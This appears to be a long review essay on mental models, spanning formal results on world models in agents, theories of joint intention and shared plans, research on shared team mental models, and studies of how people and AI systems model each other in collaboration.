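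Suppose a robot often has to push open a door that sticks, and the door opens on 70% of pushes. A researcher tells the robot to press a red or a blue button and then push the door 100 times. The robot succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than *k* times. A competent robot will press blue when *k* is 50 and red when *k* is 90. By varying *k*, the researcher can find the point where the robot switches, which will be close to 70, and so estimate how likely the door is to open from the robot's choices. The proof applies this method to every action in every state.

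The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The probabilities of what happens after each action don't change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

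If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the reconstructed probability will differ from it by no more than:

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.07 when *n* is 101, and 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. Even for an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.07 when *n* is 1,001. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a world model.

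They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The reconstruction was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem establishes that the agent has the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It therefore doesn't rule out an agent that acts from habits good enough to cover all these goals.

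### Would the theorem cover other minds?

Richens and colleagues used tasks for a single agent. One could extend their result to minds by treating other people as part of the environment, as Liu and colleagues do by including mental states in the state of the world. The state would then specify what Harold believes and wants as well as where the truck is. But several of the result's assumptions become hard to satisfy.

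One problem is that nobody can see Harold's beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to hidden states and to agents that choose partly at random, provided their success rate is more than half the best possible. But the goals must still refer to the true states, for example "make Harold believe that the truck is in the south lot". An agent might achieve such a goal without ever finding out. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, such as Harold walking south, it may not need to know the hidden states. Cifuentes left open how much of the world model could be recovered in that case.

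People also learn, which conflicts with the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. Once Harold has discovered that Grace misled him about the T-shirts, she can't return him to the state of never having known. The proof for hidden states also sets no time limit, so an agent can do well by acting at random until the right situation has come up often enough, which is a poor way to deal with a person. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if delays had a penalty.

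In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a result that is easier to apply to minds, because it concerns what an agent must remember to predict what it will observe. Suppose Grace has to bet on whether Harold will walk south. There is a 90% chance that he will if he saw the truck move, and a 10% chance if he didn't. The scene in front of her looks the same either way. If the two cases are equally common and her memory doesn't distinguish them, then however she bets, she will win half the time on average, which is 44% below the best possible rate of 90%. An agent that does much better than Grace must remember something that separates the two cases.

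Nayebi's result covers only the distinctions that an agent's tasks test. An agent that never has to predict anything that depends on Harold's beliefs need not keep track of them. An agent that does have to could win the bet by remembering either "Harold saw the truck move" or "Harold knows where the truck is". Nayebi also proved that if two agents perform the same tasks almost perfectly and remember no more than they need, their memories must contain the same distinctions, though the labels may differ. A proof of this kind can't settle Povinelli's problem, because that problem is about the labels.

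## What must members of a team share in order to coordinate?

Suppose Grace and Harold are carrying a table through a doorway, with Grace walking backwards at the front. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends this. Even so, they can fail to get the table through.

Grace may notice that the table is too wide for the door. She drops her intention because she can't succeed, but that intention never committed her to telling Harold, who goes on pushing. Or she may stop for a moment to change her grip. Harold can't see her hands, so he concludes that she has given up, and he puts his end down. Even if Harold would never make this mistake, Grace may worry that he will, and keep struggling with a slipping table instead of pausing.

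Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, make the same argument against accounts that build a joint intention out of each person's intention to do his part and beliefs about what the other intends and believes. In their example, one driver leads another until the second recognises the road home. If the second pulls over with engine trouble, the first may think the second now knows the way and drive on. Such accounts may also be too broad. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, point out that ordinary traffic is coordinated but involves no teamwork, even though two drivers approaching each other each intend to keep right, expect the other to, and know that the other expects it of them.

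### Joint intentions

In Levesque and colleagues' definition, a joint intention includes a duty to keep the other person informed. The definition builds on individual commitment. A person committed to a goal believes she has not yet achieved it and wants to. She keeps wanting to until she believes that she has succeeded, that she never will, or that she no longer has her reason for wanting it.

Replacing belief with mutual belief does not make this definition work for a pair. Two people mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. If Grace alone discovers that the table won't fit, she has to give up the goal before she and Harold mutually believe that it won't fit. Releasing them both as soon as their mutual belief lapsed would not work either, because any doubt about the other person would then end the commitment.

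Levesque and colleagues therefore require each person to have only a "weak goal". Grace has a weak goal of getting the table through the door if one of these is true:

- She does not believe the table is through, and she wants it to be.
- She believes it is through, and she wants to make this a mutual belief.
- She believes it will never go through, and she wants to make this a mutual belief.

Grace and Harold are jointly committed to getting the table through if they mutually believe that it is not yet through and that they both want it to be. They must also continue to mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that the table is through, that they can't get it through, or that their reason for doing so no longer holds.

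If Grace discovers the table is too wide, her commitment to moving it becomes a commitment to letting Harold know. He can keep pushing even if he suspects she has stopped trying, because he can rely on her to tell him. A joint intention also requires them to mutually believe, the whole time, that they are carrying the table together. This requirement would explain why people who move furniture say "ready?" and "got it". Each of them intends to lift one end only if the other lifts too, since lifting one end alone would be useless.

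This is a demanding standard. If Harold trusts Grace but believes she thinks he doesn't trust her, they have no joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues accept this result and compare it to international treaties, which usually depend on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

### Why common knowledge is hard to reach

Levesque and colleagues assume that people can always reach mutual belief, which is a strong assumption when the channel is unreliable. Computer scientists usually explain the difficulty in terms of common knowledge, which is like mutual belief but requires knowledge rather than belief. Everyone has to know the fact, know that everyone knows it, and so on.

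In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. If it arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that the second knows it. If the second general's reply arrives, the first knows that the second knows the plan, but the second doesn't know that the reply arrived. Each message that arrives adds one more level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but no finite number of messages can add every level.

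No exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose the generals had a procedure under which they sometimes attacked, but never alone. Consider the case in which they attack after the fewest successful messages. Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had not. The other general would then have to attack without receiving it, so they would both attack after one fewer successful message, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest. The generals can therefore coordinate only if they need no messages, for instance because they agreed on the time before they separated. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved more generally that agents cannot gain common knowledge by communicating over a channel that may lose messages.

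In practice, people can often settle for a high probability that a message arrives. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, sending three with the same order leaves a 0.1% chance that none arrives. People in the same room may not need messages. When the table jams in the doorway, Grace and Harold can both see it, and each can see that the other sees it. Levesque and colleagues also allow for agreements with an expiry date, which can end without anyone establishing whether the goal is still possible.

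Some philosophers doubt that joint action requires so much. *Intentional joint agency* (2013) responds to the difficulty that young children seem to cooperate intentionally long before they master the theory of mind that most accounts of shared intention presuppose. Schönherr (2018), in *Lucky joint action*, argues that people can act together even when common knowledge of their intentions would have stopped them. Suppose Grace wants to throw the table away and Harold wants to keep it. If they knew this, they would put it down and argue, but with luck they may get it through the door without finding out. The stricter accounts more plausibly describe what makes joint action robust than the minimum it requires.

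### Shared plans

Most joint projects are more complicated than moving a table, and people start them without having worked out every step. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) describe what a group needs in order to plan as it goes along. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together.

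Kate and Dan need to agree on this division of the work, which Grosz and Kraus call a recipe for making dinner. Each must intend that they make dinner together and that the other succeed at their part. Kate can't intend to make Dan's lasagna, but she can intend that he be able to make it, which gives her a reason not to use the pan he needs. A group's plan therefore consists of its members' intentions and their beliefs about one another, and requires no separate group mind.

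Dan and Kate have to agree on how to make the dessert, since they are making it together. For the appetizer, which Kate is making by herself, they only have to mutually believe that she intends to make it, is able to, and has a plan for it. Dan does not have to know how she will make it. Likewise, in a larger group, a subgroup can work out the details of its own task while the others believe only that it has a plan and can carry it out.

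The plan can also be partial. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, and the two of them may not have thought about dessert yet. At that stage they only need to mutually believe that they can find a way to make the meal, and to agree on how to choose one.

Grosz and Kraus are less strict about communication than Levesque and colleagues. If Kate burns the mushroom puffs but still intends that they make dinner, she has a reason to tell Dan, because he may be able to help. If she gives up on the whole dinner, she will tell him only if another of her intentions gives her a reason to, such as wanting him to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus see this as an advantage, because designers can build agents that behave either way. Some philosophers, such as Margaret Gilbert, hold that a joint commitment carries obligations, in which case Kate would owe Dan an explanation.

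| | Joint intention | Shared plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Beliefs about the goal** | Each person wants to achieve it, or wants to let the other know that it is achieved or impossible | Each person intends that the group achieve it |
| **Beliefs about the method** | They are carrying out the action together | They have a recipe, or a way to find one |
| **Beliefs about each person's part** | The theory gives few details | Whoever has a task intends to do it and is able to |
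| **If someone finds the goal impossible** | That person must try to let the others know | That person tells the others if it serves an intention he or she still has |

### The theory of shared mental models

The formal accounts specify what team members should believe, but psychologists wanted to know why some real teams work better than others. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) trace this research to a 1990 observation by Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas that expert teams could coordinate without communicating directly. In 1993, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Sharolyn Converse explained this by arguing that team members with similar mental models can predict what their teammates will need and do, even when they have no time to talk.

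They proposed that an effective team shares four mental models. For a crew of furniture movers, these might include the following:

| Model | What the movers might know |
| --- | --- |
| Equipment | How much weight the trolley can take |
| Task | Which items to load first, and what to do if the stairs are wet |
| Team interaction | Who gives the signal to lift |
| Team | Who is strongest, and who has a bad back |

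Later researchers usually combine the first two as knowledge of the task, or "taskwork", and the last two as knowledge of the team, or "teamwork". Only some of this knowledge is about minds. A mover's model of the trolley is a model of a device, like the models Kempton's informants had of their thermostats. But to predict that a colleague will try to lift too much, the mover needs some idea of what the colleague believes about his own strength.

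Team members do not need to know all the same things. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) gives the example of a research team whose members have different skills and knowledge, and may even disagree, but can work together as long as they understand these differences well enough. Psychologists use the term "transactive memory system" for a team's division of knowledge together with its members' awareness of who knows what. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus) reviewed 65 studies of team cognition and found that only four had looked at both transactive memory and shared mental models.

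### Do teams with similar models perform better?

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000) tested the theory with 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. Each student separately rated how closely various concepts were related, and the researchers used a network program to compare each pair's ratings. Pairs with more similar models of the task or the team tended to work together better and perform better on later missions.

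How well the pairs worked together fully accounted for the link between the similarity of their mental models and their performance. This fits the theory that similar models help by making coordination easier. The effects were probably modest. A later meta-analysis reports correlations of 0.17 between similarity and teamwork and 0.14 between similarity and performance for a study of 56 teams that is very likely this one.

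The meta-analysis *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies covering 1,511 groups. After correction for unreliable measurements, the average correlation between the similarity of members' models and team performance was 0.33 across 1,363 groups, so similarity accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance. The average correlation with team process, which includes planning, coordinating and helping one another, was 0.22 across 1,238 groups.

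The link with performance was fairly consistent, but the link with process varied a good deal from study to study. It depended partly on how researchers had measured the models:

| What team members did | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated how closely concepts were related | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Sorted cards or arranged concepts on a map | 0.17 | 0.31 |
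| Answered a questionnaire | −0.05 | 0.39 |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that questionnaires fail to predict process because they record what people know but not how they organise it. Yet questionnaires predicted performance at least as well as the other two methods did. This is odd if similar models improve performance by improving coordination, because a measure that does not predict coordination should then be worse at predicting performance. Questionnaires may also measure something else that helps teams, such as how much their members know. But each figure in the table comes from three to nine correlations, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against reading much into comparisons between particular methods.

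### A team can share a mistake

Similarity is how closely members' models match one another, while accuracy is how closely they match the facts, or in practice an expert's model. If all the movers wrongly believe that the wardrobe belongs upstairs, their models are similar but inaccurate, and they may still carry it up in perfect coordination. The 2010 meta-analysis of measurement methods covered only similarity.

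Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, studied both in 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Ten weeks after the teams formed, every member rated how closely 14 statements about equipment and procedures were related to one another, comparing all 91 pairs. They then did the same for 14 statements about teamwork, such as "Team members trust each other." A program turned each person's ratings into a network that linked the most closely related statements.

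Lim and Klein measured similarity by the share of links that two soldiers' networks had in common. If two networks contained 30 different links in total and 6 appeared in both, their similarity was 0.2. They measured accuracy by comparing each soldier's network with the combined ratings of three experienced captains. Three weeks later, the teams spent a day in the jungle on six exercises, such as laying an ambush and evacuating injured soldiers, while assessors rated their speed and the quality of their work.

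| Mental model | Correlation between similarity and performance | Correlation between accuracy and performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taskwork | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Teamwork | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The study does not establish that accuracy is more important than similarity for taskwork, although it looks that way. The teams came from three battalions with different trainers and assessors, and once Lim and Klein allowed for differences between battalions, similarity was the stronger predictor. Accuracy and similarity are also hard to separate, because soldiers who all agree with the experts must agree with one another.

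Lim and Klein expected similar mental models to help teams more when the models were accurate, since a team should gain little from sharing a mistaken one. They found no sign of this, though they note that such effects are hard to detect and that a sample of 71 teams limited their statistical power. A 2005 laboratory study by Mathieu and colleagues did find the effect for models of teamwork.

Lim and Klein, unlike the flight-simulation study, found a direct link between similarity and performance. They suggest that soldiers reacting to an ambush have little time to talk and must rely on what they already share. Yet after ten weeks of training together, the average similarity within a team was only 0.20, compared with 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork among the three captains.

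### Do ratings capture what people share?

These low scores may partly reflect the test. A soldier who rates whether trust is related to open communication is describing teams in general, but in an ambush he needs to predict whether the man beside him will cover the left side of the road. Lim and Klein acknowledge that they chose the statements themselves and that their networks do not represent causes. Knowing that two things go together is often not enough to choose an action, as Grace found with the south door.

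*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) describes a more general problem, which is that researchers never observe a mental model directly and have to build their own model of it. Surveys, interviews and ratings depend on introspection, which is not fully reliable, and reveal only what the researcher thought to ask about. The questions may also change the mental model by drawing attention to something the person had not considered. Watching people work avoids these problems, but their behaviour also depends on stress, tiredness and workload.

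Nancy Cooke and her colleagues proposed a more radical alternative in 2013, called interactive team cognition. They regard team cognition as an activity between people, and think researchers should study it in the whole team, in the setting where the team works. To find out how well Grace and Harold coordinate, researchers would record what they say and do as they turn the table, instead of comparing what each knows beforehand. The pair might manage well with different ideas of the route if Harold calls out "left a bit" at the right moment.

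The flight-simulation study is compatible with both views, since similar models helped only through the way the pairs worked together. The review of 65 studies is harder to reconcile with Cooke's view, because DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that team cognition helped to predict performance even after they had allowed for teamwork behaviour and motivation. This suggests that what members know matters in addition to how they interact, unless the measures of behaviour missed something important. Members also build up shared knowledge by working together and then use it to guide how they work together.

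### Finding mismatches in dialogue

Researchers can also use a team's conversation to infer what its members believe as they work. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) tried this in *Are you with me?* with 20 pairs of people playing a video game. One player, the spotter, had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The other, the photographer, had powerful binoculars but relied on the spotter to know what to look for. Each pair played four eight-minute levels.

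A language model processed the transcripts, updating a record of each player's beliefs, goals and commitments after every remark. It looked for four kinds of mismatch:

- **Contradiction.** One player believes something and the other believes the opposite.
- **Omission.** One player's model lacks something that the other believes.
- **False belief.** A player believes something that is known to be wrong.
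- **Unsupported belief.** Nothing available confirms or contradicts what a player believes.

The system found 1,447 mismatches, between 44 and 176 per pair. Most were omissions, and false and unsupported beliefs were rare. Many pairs contradicted each other less by the last level, but their rates of omission changed less.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz predicted each pair's number of mismatches in the fourth level from its average over the first three, and the predictions correlated with the actual numbers at 0.56. They caution that this may only mean that some pairs consistently have more mismatches than others, in which case an early mismatch need not cause later ones.

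The evidence that these mismatches harm performance is much weaker, because Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared the scores of only two pairs. The pair with fewer mismatches scored 8 out of 19 for identifying targets, and the other scored 5. Many of the omissions may also have been harmless. The system infers omissions partly from what players say, so it could count one when a player understood something but didn't mention it. And a photographer who knows what to look for doesn't need to know everything in the spotter's instructions.

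## How do people and AI systems model each other when they work together?

A nurse who often sends blood samples to the laboratory by robot will form a mental model of the robot. She may have learned that it copes well with crowded corridors but gets stuck at heavy doors. The robot may have a model of her too, which might include her goal of getting this sample to the laboratory before noon. It may also model what she believes about it. If that model includes her expectation that the robot will get stuck at the next door, the robot can predict that she will walk over and hold the door open.

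Tabrez and colleagues call the robot's model of the nurse a first-order mental model, and the robot's model of how the nurse sees it a second-order one. Researchers have most often studied a person's model of the machine, like the nurse's model of the robot, usually in situations where an AI system gives advice and the person decides whether to take it.

### Learning when an AI is wrong

A person who takes advice from an AI needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game set on an assembly line to study how people learn this. An AI called Marvin recommended labelling each object as defective or not. Participants could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. Participants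 could not judge the objects themselves, so all they could learn was when to trust Marvin.

If Marvin is right about 80% of objects, a person who always accepts its advice breaks even. A person who knows exactly which objects it gets wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One participant lost money on a small red circle and started overriding Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles and did the same for those. After one more mistake with a small red circle, she realised that the colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

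People did better when one simple rule described Marvin's mistakes, such as "red squares", than when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally did worse when the objects had more features. Bansal and colleagues also concluded that errors are easier to learn when they follow a rule without exceptions. They excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless ones, which probably makes the learning look easier than it was.

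Later studies suggest that people's expectations of an AI often change slowly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with an AI's help. After each task, participants found out whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change.

They may still have learned something. Suppose a person starts out 70% confident in the AI, as if she had seen it succeed on seven of ten earlier tasks. By Bayes' rule, one more success should raise her confidence only to 8/11, or 73%, and she may not bother to report such a small change. When people did change their estimates, the changes were on average close to those given by Bayes' rule. But this average leaves out every case in which people should have changed their estimates and didn't.

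Seeing an AI fail at something easy may not reduce people's trust much more than seeing it fail at something hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid to use the tool, and would receive 50 cents if it drew their diagram correctly. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents among people who saw errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents among those who saw errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their bids also reflected how well they expected to do that.

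People can understand how an AI works without knowing when it will fail. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read about how the system worked understood it better, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reports that people who won more often at a word game with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities. It concludes that people need to study an AI's behaviour as well as the technology behind it.

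### When a more accurate AI makes the pair worse

An update can make a person's model of an AI out of date. Suppose 20% of the objects in the Marvin game are small circles, and a participant has learned to override Marvin only on those. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the update is compatible with her model, Marvin now gets some small circles right and makes no new mistakes. If it is incompatible, Marvin gets every small circle right but starts getting large red squares wrong, which make up 15% of the objects. The table shows what she would earn on average.

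| Version of Marvin | Accuracy | Earnings per object with her old model | Earnings per object once she has learned the new errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 80% | 3.2 cents | – |
| Compatible update | 85% | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Incompatible update | 85% | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

After the incompatible update, she trusts Marvin about the large red squares and loses 16 cents on each. She also presses the button for every small circle, though Marvin's advice on those is now reliable.

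*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI that was updated halfway through 150 rounds. Compatible and incompatible updates improved the AI's accuracy equally, but only the compatible ones raised people's earnings. After an incompatible update, people earned less than if they had kept the old, less accurate AI, because they had to relearn when it made mistakes. Developers can make an update more compatible by adding a penalty in training for mistakes that the old version didn't make, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) found that developers could often get a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by fitting this penalty to each user.

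These early experiments used simple classifiers, but updates to large language models also cause new mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly. Llama 3 had misjudged 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 got right, so the update was an improvement overall.

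People may not notice when an AI system they use has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day for a month. Partway through, Mistral moved its chatbot to a new system, which users would have seen mainly as a renamed option. The chatbot's comments became nearly three times as long and its judgements more cautious. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), users typically have no record of what an update changed and no way to refuse it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that people often keep trusting an AI after an update has made it worse.

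### Pursuing a goal that only the person knows

A machine can avoid some misunderstandings by modelling the person. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, it watches someone act and infers what she wants, but it does not consider that she might be trying to teach it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both players get the same reward:

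R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The reward depends on the state of the world *s*, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and what the person wants, θ. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches her.

Suppose Grace and a robot are making sandwiches for a party. An egg sandwich is worth 0.52 points to her and a cheese sandwich 0.48. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1 but considers every split equally likely. Grace makes two sandwiches while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 egg sandwiches, 90 cheese sandwiches or 50 of each.

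If Grace ignores how her choice affects the robot, she makes two egg sandwiches, worth 1.04 points. The robot infers that she prefers egg, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 more, worth 46.8 points, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1 point for her own sandwiches. But the robot can infer that she likes the two kinds about equally, so it makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51 points.

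Grace does better if she chooses sandwiches that teach the robot what she likes. Her teaching works only if she knows how the robot will interpret her choice, and the robot knows she is choosing with that in mind. If the robot expects a lesson and Grace just makes what she likes, it will misread her preferences. The robot also has a reason to ask questions or experiment when it is unsure what she wants, since it gets no reward for pursuing the wrong goal. Tabrez and colleagues report that good solutions to such games involve both active teaching and active learning.

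### Legible and predictable motion

A person working beside a robot also needs to know what the robot is trying to do. Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished two ways in which its movements can meet her expectations:

- **Predictable motion** is what an observer expects once she knows the goal. The robot chooses a path that makes P(path | goal) high.
- **Legible motion** lets an observer work out the goal early. The robot chooses a path that makes P(goal | path so far) high as soon as possible.

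Both definitions assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. She can then judge each possible goal by how much of a detour the robot would be making if it were heading there:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal)

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups, each 10 units away, and the observer at first considers both equally likely targets. If the arm moves straight towards the left cup for 4 units, that cup is 6 units away and the right cup is 6.5 units away. The detour is 0 for the left cup and 0.5 for the right, so the observer should give the left cup a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%.

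If the arm swings out to the left instead, after 4 units the left cup might be 6.4 units away and the right cup 7.6. The detours are 0.4 and 1.6, and the probability that the left cup is the target rises to 77%. The observer can reach for the other cup sooner, although the robot's path is slightly longer.

But the straight path is more predictable. To someone who already knows that the robot wants the left cup, the swing is only about two thirds as probable as the straight reach and may look like a mistake. A very wide swing could also lead someone who doesn't know the goal to think that the robot wants neither cup.

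To plan a legible movement, the robot has to model what the observer will infer about it. Other second-order methods model inferences about more than a single goal. Tabrez and colleagues describe work by Huang and others in which a robot assumes that a person is learning its priorities from its behaviour, and chooses the examples that would teach her most. For instance, a passenger can learn more about how a self-driving car balances speed against safety by watching it join heavy traffic than by watching it drive on an empty road. Brooks and Szafir's method instead uses a person's actions to infer what she believes about the robot. For example, if the nurse walks over to hold a door, she probably thinks the robot can't open it.

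### Explaining a plan by correcting the listener's model

A good plan can look bad to someone who has different information. In model reconciliation, the machine compares its own model with its estimate of the person's model. It then tells the person the smallest set of differences that would make its plan the best one in their model too.

Suppose the hospital robot takes the west corridor to the laboratory, and the nurse wonders why. The robot's model differs from hers in three ways.

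| Route | Time in the nurse's model | Time in the robot's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| East corridor | 2 minutes | Impossible, because the fire door is locked |
| Basement | 4 minutes | Impossible, because the lift is broken |
| West corridor | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Courtyard | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

If the robot tells her only about the fire door, she will think it should have gone through the basement. If it tells her only about the lift, she will still prefer the east corridor. Once she knows about both, the west corridor is the fastest route in her model as well. The robot doesn't need to correct her about the courtyard, which is slower than the west corridor whichever figure is right.

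The robot needs a good estimate of what the person believes. If the nurse already knows about the lift, half the explanation wastes her time, and if she has also heard that the west corridor is closed, the explanation won't convince her. The robot's own model of the building may also be wrong. If someone unlocked the fire door ten minutes ago and the robot's model still has it locked, the robot will persuade her to give up a correct belief.

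Explanations from real AI systems can have this effect. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested AI advice on more than 1,500 people. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, people did about as well when the AI showed only its confidence level. The explanations were not tailored to each person's beliefs, so the experiment did not test model reconciliation. But a more persuasive explanation would not solve the problem, because the person would still need to be able to tell when to reject it.

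### Do people and AI do better together?

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone, especially on tasks that involved making decisions. People's attitude to the AI may be part of the problem. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams did worse on difficult tasks when participants thought their teammate was an AI, even though a human expert was secretly controlling it. However, the expert may also have behaved differently while posing as a machine.

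Newer results from conversations with language models are more encouraging. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone got 55.5% right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone.

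Riedl and Weidmann estimate that, after adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, and Llama helped them although it was usually wrong on its own, so they were not just copying the AI's answers.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people received advice from an AI but could not reply to it. On every question where the AI was wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who worked alone. This suggests that a conversation helps people catch mistakes or get something useful out of a wrong answer. But the two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, which could explain some of the difference.

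The people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34, but this estimate is uncertain because it relied on only three solo questions per person. In a subgroup who answered six solo questions, the correlation was 0.64.

To find out why some people worked better with AI, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate how far each person's messages took account of what the chatbot knew and could do. For example, a person might describe a diagram that the chatbot can't see. People who did more of this perspective-taking scored higher when working with AI, but not reliably higher when working alone. The chatbot also gave better answers when a person did more of it than they usually did.

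Perspective-taking had a fairly weak rank correlation (0.22) with the part of people's skill with AI that their solo ability did not predict. It is also hard to measure. Human raters often disagreed about it, although their combined ratings agreed moderately well with those of the language models. Since the ratings were based on people's messages, a person who habitually writes clear, complete questions could score well without thinking about the chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for features such as length and spelling, but they acknowledge that an observational study can't show that perspective-taking caused the better results.

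### When shared records go out of date

People increasingly work with AI agents on projects that last for months. Lindley and colleagues studied how such teams keep their understanding of the work up to date. They followed four members of a scientific team that was building its work around AI agents and seven members of a machine-learning research team. They also recorded their own use of a shared repository of goals, documents and instructions for agents.

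The scientists had an agent ask them structured questions before it began an analysis. Three people gave three different answers to one question, revealing a disagreement that they could then settle. But much of the discussion around the screen never reached the agent or the shared files. A colleague who later took over the work could see what the agent had produced but not always why.

The machine-learning team relied on regular meetings. Between meetings, members could believe they were pursuing the same objective while disagreeing about priorities or what would count as success. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could keep up with.

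In Lindley and colleagues' own repository, agents consulted the written goals first, but people often changed their minds in meetings without updating those goals. The repository held transcripts of 186 meetings, and it was hard to tell which ones an agent was taking into account. An agent could therefore follow a goal exactly as written even though the team no longer held it. Lindley and colleagues recommend checking whether a goal or plan is still current before any action that would be hard to undo. Their studies were small and did not measure whether such checks improve results.

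### Should the machine keep a model of the person?

Lindley and colleagues observe that in research on explaining AI, the person often learns about the AI while the AI maintains no model of the person. They base this on their reading of earlier research and did not survey current products. Some chatbots save facts from earlier conversations, such as that a user is vegetarian, but a chatbot can't work out from such a fact what the user is trying to do today or whether she trusts the chatbot too much.

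Riedl and Weidmann also suggest that people adapt to the AI but the AI doesn't adapt to them. Their evidence is indirect. They could predict people's results fairly well from each person's skill and each question's difficulty, without assuming that particular people and questions suited each other. Both chatbots they studied date from 2024, so newer ones may adapt more.

An AI system could work better with a person if it had a model of them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that changed its behaviour according to how much the user trusted it. People made better decisions, relying on it less when their trust was too high and more when it was too low. However, the researchers gave the assistant each user's trust level, and simple methods for inferring trust from the interaction history worked poorly.

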